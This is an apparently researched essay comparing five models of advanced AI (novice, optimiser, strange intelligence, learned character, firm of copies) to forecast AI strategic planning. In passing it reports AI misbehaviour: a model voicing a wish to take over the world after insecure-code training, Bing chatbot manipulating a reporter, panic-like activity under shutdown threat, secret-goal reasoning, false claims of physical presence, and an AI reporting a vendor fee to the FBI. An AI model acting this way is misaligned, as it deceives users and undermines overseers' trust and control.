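People can agree about all of these results and still make opposite forecasts, because they picture advanced AI differently. For example, all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' trial lost money. Someone who thinks of AI as a brilliant beginner could expect the next attempt to go better. Someone who thinks of it as an alien mind, very good at some things and very bad at others, would have less reason to expect improvement. Someone who imagines advanced AI as a near-perfect planner might think the trial irrelevant, since today's systems are nothing like that.

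We can predict what advanced AI systems will do by analogy with people, using a human-like model, or without that analogy, using a non-human model. Five such models are common, and they imply different answers about whether planning skill comes with other abilities, how much experience it requires, and what planning failures look like.

### The gifted novice

One model of AI is the young prodigy, who is good at abstract subjects but lacks practical wisdom. Aristotle's young geometer is an early version, and Johnson's "child genius" is a recent one. The comparison is plausible because people can master abstract subjects early but acquire practical judgement slowly. AI training has a similar bias, because an AI gets far more feedback on mathematics than on running companies.

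Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that no amount of intelligence makes a living cell age faster in an experiment. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He also rejects the analogy between AI and humans, and recommends thinking of AI as an alien.

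If AI is a gifted novice, it should become good at planning later than at mathematics, and only with practice. It should need less practice than most people. At first it should make beginners' mistakes, such as trusting the wrong supplier or charging too little, and it should make fewer of them as it practices.

The analogy is weakest on experience. A 20-year-old who opens a shop has been a customer for years, while a language model has read more about shops than any shopkeeper but has never been in one. After a year of running the shop, the 20-year-old will also be more skilled, whereas a model will have only its notes from that year unless its developers train it on what happened.

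### The ideal optimiser

An ideal optimiser finds the best available route to any goal. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical version. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes a similar ideal informally and argues that human brains fall far short of it. Our brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over shares of the meat, and they struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone who had one after another for 16 hours a day would have 5,760 a month. Nobody comes close, so a better-designed mind could improve greatly on ours.

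An ideal optimiser's planning can't lag behind its other abilities, because all it does is choose actions that lead to a goal. It needs experience only to learn the facts it can't infer. It would rarely choose a plan that was bad given what it knew, so its failures would usually come from missing information, too few resources, or a goal that people didn't share.

*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's argument that it is a fallacy to think of intelligence as "pure", meaning separate from the limitations, biases and goals of a particular kind of agent. Human learning, for example, depends on curiosity, on watching where other people look, and on wanting to cooperate and imitate. Kelly adds that real computers have limited time and memory, and that a machine that does everything can't match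 specialised machines at each task.

Kelly's argument is good evidence that no real system will be ideal at everything. But a dangerous AI would only have to be better at strategy than the people opposing it, which a general-purpose system could be without matching the best possible strategy machine. Mitchell's objection is more serious because, if it is right, we can't predict how a system will learn just from how powerful it is. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning about imagining what a superintelligence would say: "it is only your own mind talking." The ideal optimiser is useful for estimating what might be possible, but it is little help in predicting how close any particular system will come.

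### Strange intelligence

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some tasks but have serious deficits that are unusual in adults. Schneider's examples include inventing facts, flattering users and behaving erratically, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in 2023 when it tried to break up a reporter's marriage. AI may never go through a stage of being just like a normal person, because developers would have to make it worse at what it does best. Someone who waits for that stage before worrying about superintelligence could wait too long.

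Some of these deficits now matter less, though models may have weaknesses elsewhere. Mollick writes that the newest models are still uneven, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts, which makes the unevenness harder to describe.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop Schneider's idea into an argument against ranking all minds on a single scale:

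1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and an agent can do well with some and badly with others.
3. Nobody can list and weight them all without making arbitrary choices, and different reasonable weights can put different agents on top, as in the earlier example of Systems A and B.
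4. So no single number can measure general intelligence without being arbitrary.
5. AI has a different architecture from ours, a different history and different goals, so its pattern of strengths and weaknesses will probably be different too.
6. A result on one kind of task is therefore poor evidence about an AI's other abilities.

They call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it works and behaves like ours, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, and an AI is stranger than an octopus.

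An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone has changed the picture in ways that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this shows a blind spot, like those that optical illusions reveal in people, and doesn't prove that the system lacks high ability. A high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that an AI has broad ability either, because we can't assume that the test predicts other abilities in a machine, even if it may do so in people.

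This is good advice about single results. But failure on many varied tasks would still count against high general ability, and success would count in favour of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn only against relying on one task or a small range of tasks.

The argument also depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If systems that are better at one task are nearly always better at the others, almost any choice of weights will produce the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge this when they write that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. The correlations might not be weak in an AI.

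Under the strange-intelligence model, an AI may or may not become capable of strategic planning as it gains other abilities. The amount of experience it needs could differ from task to task in ways people wouldn't guess. Its failures should include blunders that few people would make, sometimes in the middle of brilliant work.

### A character learned from human text

*The persona selection model*, a 2026 post by researchers at Anthropic, proposes a much more human-like model. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate the people and fictional characters in its training text, because predicting what they will say requires some grasp of what they want and believe. Later training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. To predict what an AI assistant will do, we should ask what this character would do.

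The post compares later training to updating probabilities on evidence:

P(character | response) ∝ P(character) × P(response | character)

Suppose a model initially treats a careful Assistant and a reckless one as equally likely. Its developers then train it to check a supplier's references before paying. If a careful character would do this 90% of the time and a reckless one 30% of the time, the probability of the careful character rises to

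0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

The model should then be more careful in other situations as well.

Some surprising evidence supports human-like models of AI. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it began to express a desire to take over the world. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, began answering other questions as if it lived in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. A Claude model running a vending machine business promised to deliver products "in person" and told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Researchers also found that a pattern of activity inside one Claude model, which appears when people in stories panic, appeared when the model was threatened with shutdown.

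On this model, an AI gets most of its experience second-hand, from training text full of generals, founders and negotiators, so it can imitate people who plan. But a novelist who writes about a great general can't give the general better plans than the novelist can think of. The AI should likewise plan only as well as the underlying language model's abilities allow. Its failures should combine human-like motives with poor execution, and sometimes follow familiar plots. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about a secret goal, the continuation described a goal of making paperclips, which comes from well-known stories about AI takeover.

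This account can explain almost any behaviour, which is its weakness. Human-like behaviour supports it, and the account's defenders can attribute errors, such as the output that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the language model's limited ability to play the character. That may be right, but it makes failures weak evidence for or against the account.

Its authors are also unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the character explains. One view is that the underlying model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. A rival view is that the model is like an operating system and only the character has goals. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled agents without human characters, as AlphaZero showed. The authors didn't notice their account becoming a worse guide to AI behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly increased this kind of training,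 but they think it could. Practice on long tasks is a likely way to produce better strategic planners, and it could also make them less like any character in human text.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that people use "alien" for several properties. An AI might have unfamiliar goals, an unusual mix of abilities, or concepts that divide up the world differently from ours. It can have one of these without the others, so an AI could have a recognisable character and a very strange set of skills.

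### A firm of copies

Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers many AI systems working together. Human companies struggle to hire good people and can't duplicate the ones they have. An AI company could copy its best engineer or a whole successful team, including their judgement and tacit knowledge. Copies could send what they learned back to a central AI acting as chief executive, which would then know about every customer conversation. The company could also spend billions of dollars a year on computing power for the chief executive to simulate the consequences of thousands of strategies.

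If this is right, most AI systems don't have to be good strategic planners. A company needs only one that is, because it can copy it. If 1,000 copies each work for a day and share everything they learn, the company also gains more than two and a half years of working experience. But it still can't find out in a day whether customers will renew an annual contract.

The typical failure would be the same mistake in many places at once. Patel also cites the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that a company must check its internal planning against an outside measure of success, such as profits and losses. Otherwise, a very large company could drift from what its customers want, however closely its copies agreed with one another.

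Patel is only 25% sure that automated firms will work roughly like this. The essay also assumes AI that can already do almost anything a person can, so it isn't evidence about whether strategic skill will come with other abilities. It does explain how quickly the skill could spread once a single system had it.

| Model | Does planning arrive with other abilities? | Experience needed | Typical failures |
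|---|---|---|---|
| Gifted novice | Later, with practice | A lot, but less than most people need | Beginners' mistakes, which become rarer |
| Ideal optimiser | Yes, because it is the same ability | Only enough to supply missing facts | Few bad plans, but possibly harmful goals |
| Strange intelligence | Perhaps | Hard to guess from human learning | Blunders alongside superhuman work |
| Character learned from text | As far as the language model's abilities allow | Mostly second-hand | Human-like motives, poorly executed |
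| Firm of copies | One copy has to acquire it | One copy's experience can serve all | The same mistake in many places |

### Two ways the human analogy misleads

Yudkowsky (2006) warned that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". Comparing AI with people makes this mistake easy, and can lead us to expect too little or too much of AI.

We expect too little when we treat the best humans as a ceiling. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says people tend to picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because those are the only minds they deal with. His own line starts with a mouse, then a chimpanzee, and puts the village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other, with a long stretch beyond them. The two men, whom a chimpanzee couldn't tell apart, have the same brain parts and differ at most by some minor genetic changes.

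The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. He and Yudkowsky may have been measuring different things, since two brains can have nearly the same design and still differ enormously in their ability at physics. But Yudkowsky is right that the range of human intelligence doesn't show where the limit is.

Yudkowsky's diagram extends the scale of intelligence past humans but still places every mind on a single line. Kelly objects to using a single line, and asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it can't do most of what people can. An AI could likewise be far better than Einstein at mathematics without being far better than an average shopkeeper at business.

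Abilities don't necessarily go together in AI as they do in people. A great mathematician may not be a good shopkeeper, but we can safely assume they know not to restock a vending machine with goods that haven't arrived. Human experts have the ordinary competence of an adult as well as their expertise, so we rarely need to check for it, but we do need to check for it in an AI.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these assumptions. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had done on a different question, and asked again. Across 18,972 cases, people mostly changed their minds in predictable ways. For example, someone might trust a model with simple arithmetic after it solved a college physics problem, but draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

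An example from the paper shows how a more capable model can give worse results in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose a user recognises the first model's limit and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. The same user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics, gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and gets 100 wrong answers out of 300.

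Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because people overestimated the largest models. The models were from the GPT-4 era, so the details are out of date. But as AI gets better at extremely hard problems, people have more reason to make the same mistake. A company's directors who have just seen an AI prove a famous conjecture may be too ready to let it set their prices.

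### Do human correlations carry over to AI?

Test scores are at least as closely related across AI models as across people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 tests of AI systems. The median is 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives a figure of 90% for five tests and 19 models, compared with 40% to 60% for a typical set of human tests.

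This looks like a strong argument against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, since it suggests that a single scale loses little information after all. But the correlations are partly a result of progress over time. Suppose two old models and two new ones have these scores:

| | Mathematics | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 20 | 22 |
| Old model B | 22 | 20 |
| New model A | 80 | 82 |
| New model B | 82 | 80 |

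Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and business performance is 0.998. But within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at business, so the correlation is −1. The overall correlation reflects the fact that later models are better at both, and it can't be used to decide which of two current models should run a shop.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same warning about tests that cover many years of models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* adds that models learn from much of the same text, and that companies train with the well-known tests in mind. It also finds signs that the general factor has weakened. On four tests, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024. The later figure comes from four models, so it is very weak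 evidence.

Even a strong general factor doesn't explain all the differences between AI models' test scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension approximates the results of 39 tests well, but that some of the remaining variation follows a pattern it calls "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. These remaining differences could matter a lot for strategy, because the usual tests include so little of it.

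A general factor also doesn't show that AI and people find the same things difficult. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) confirmed the factor across 156 models and compared ten models with people on tests that psychologists use. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part for them.

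The models always had the full record, and several still scored close to zero on a harder version that used pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 in one setup when the researchers added text to the picture, although the text contained no new information about the game. On another test, where players work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, weaker models often found the right rule but then failed to keep following it. The human sample is very small, but the difference between the two patterns is large.

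It is therefore still unclear whether the human link between intelligence and strategic judgement carries over to AI. In people, the two may be linked by a shared brain design or by growing up among other people. In AI, the link may come mostly from more computing power and training data, which improve many abilities at once. If so, later generations of models would be likely to plan better, but the link would be a poor guide to how well any one model plans.

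### How the models compare with the evidence

Several models can explain why AI proves famous conjectures but loses money in business. A gifted novice would do both, and a strange intelligence might. The model of AI as a firm of copies fits the mathematics well, because many agents can divide up a proof and check each part. It also fits Mollick's literature course, where none of the agents that Fable 5.2 used as critics noticed that the website was joyless.

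The strange-intelligence model is consistent with nearly any pattern of AI abilities. It would have fit AI that ran shops very well but couldn't do algebra. Suppose there are ten broad abilities, and the model predicts only that AI will lag in two of them. There are 45 possible pairs, so each gets a probability of about 2%. The novice model predicts that AI will lag in the abilities that people learn slowly through experience. If it gives one pair a 40% chance and AI does lag in that pair, its odds relative to the strange-intelligence model should rise by a factor of 18.

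However, we can also predict from how developers train AI, without any human analogy, that skills should lag where feedback is slow or unreliable. The two explanations disagree about skills that take people years to learn but give a machine quick feedback. People need about ten years of serious play to become chess masters, while AlphaZero needed hours. The explanations also disagree about things most adults notice without special training, such as the fact that a website full of tests isn't fun. In both cases, the explanation based on training is more accurate.

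The novice model also does a poor job of explaining how AIs fail. One AI reported a vending machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI, which no beginner would do. That seems more like a scene from a story about a wronged businessman, which fits the character model. Self-conditioning, in which an AI that has made mistakes goes on to make more, also fits, because a careless character would do the same. But this effect disappeared in AIs that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which suggests that the character model may become less useful as such training grows.

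The ideal optimiser model poorly describes agents that did worse than a simple program with fixed rules at running a software company. It is most accurate in chess, where Leela can beat masters after starting without a rook, although special training makes even Leela much better at playing from behind. These failures are weak evidence against the model as a prediction about far more capable future systems.

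Current systems therefore best fit the model of a strange intelligence, whose strengths depend on how developers trained it and which often behaves like a character from human text. Practice should still help, as the novice model predicts. To test how widely it helps, developers could train an AI to run vending machines as well as a good human owner, then put it in charge of a café. A human owner would still be able to use most of what they had learned about suppliers, customers and cash. If the AI could too, practice in harmless businesses might also make AI better at planning against people. If it had to relearn almost everything, skill in one kind of business would be a much weaker warning sign of that ability.
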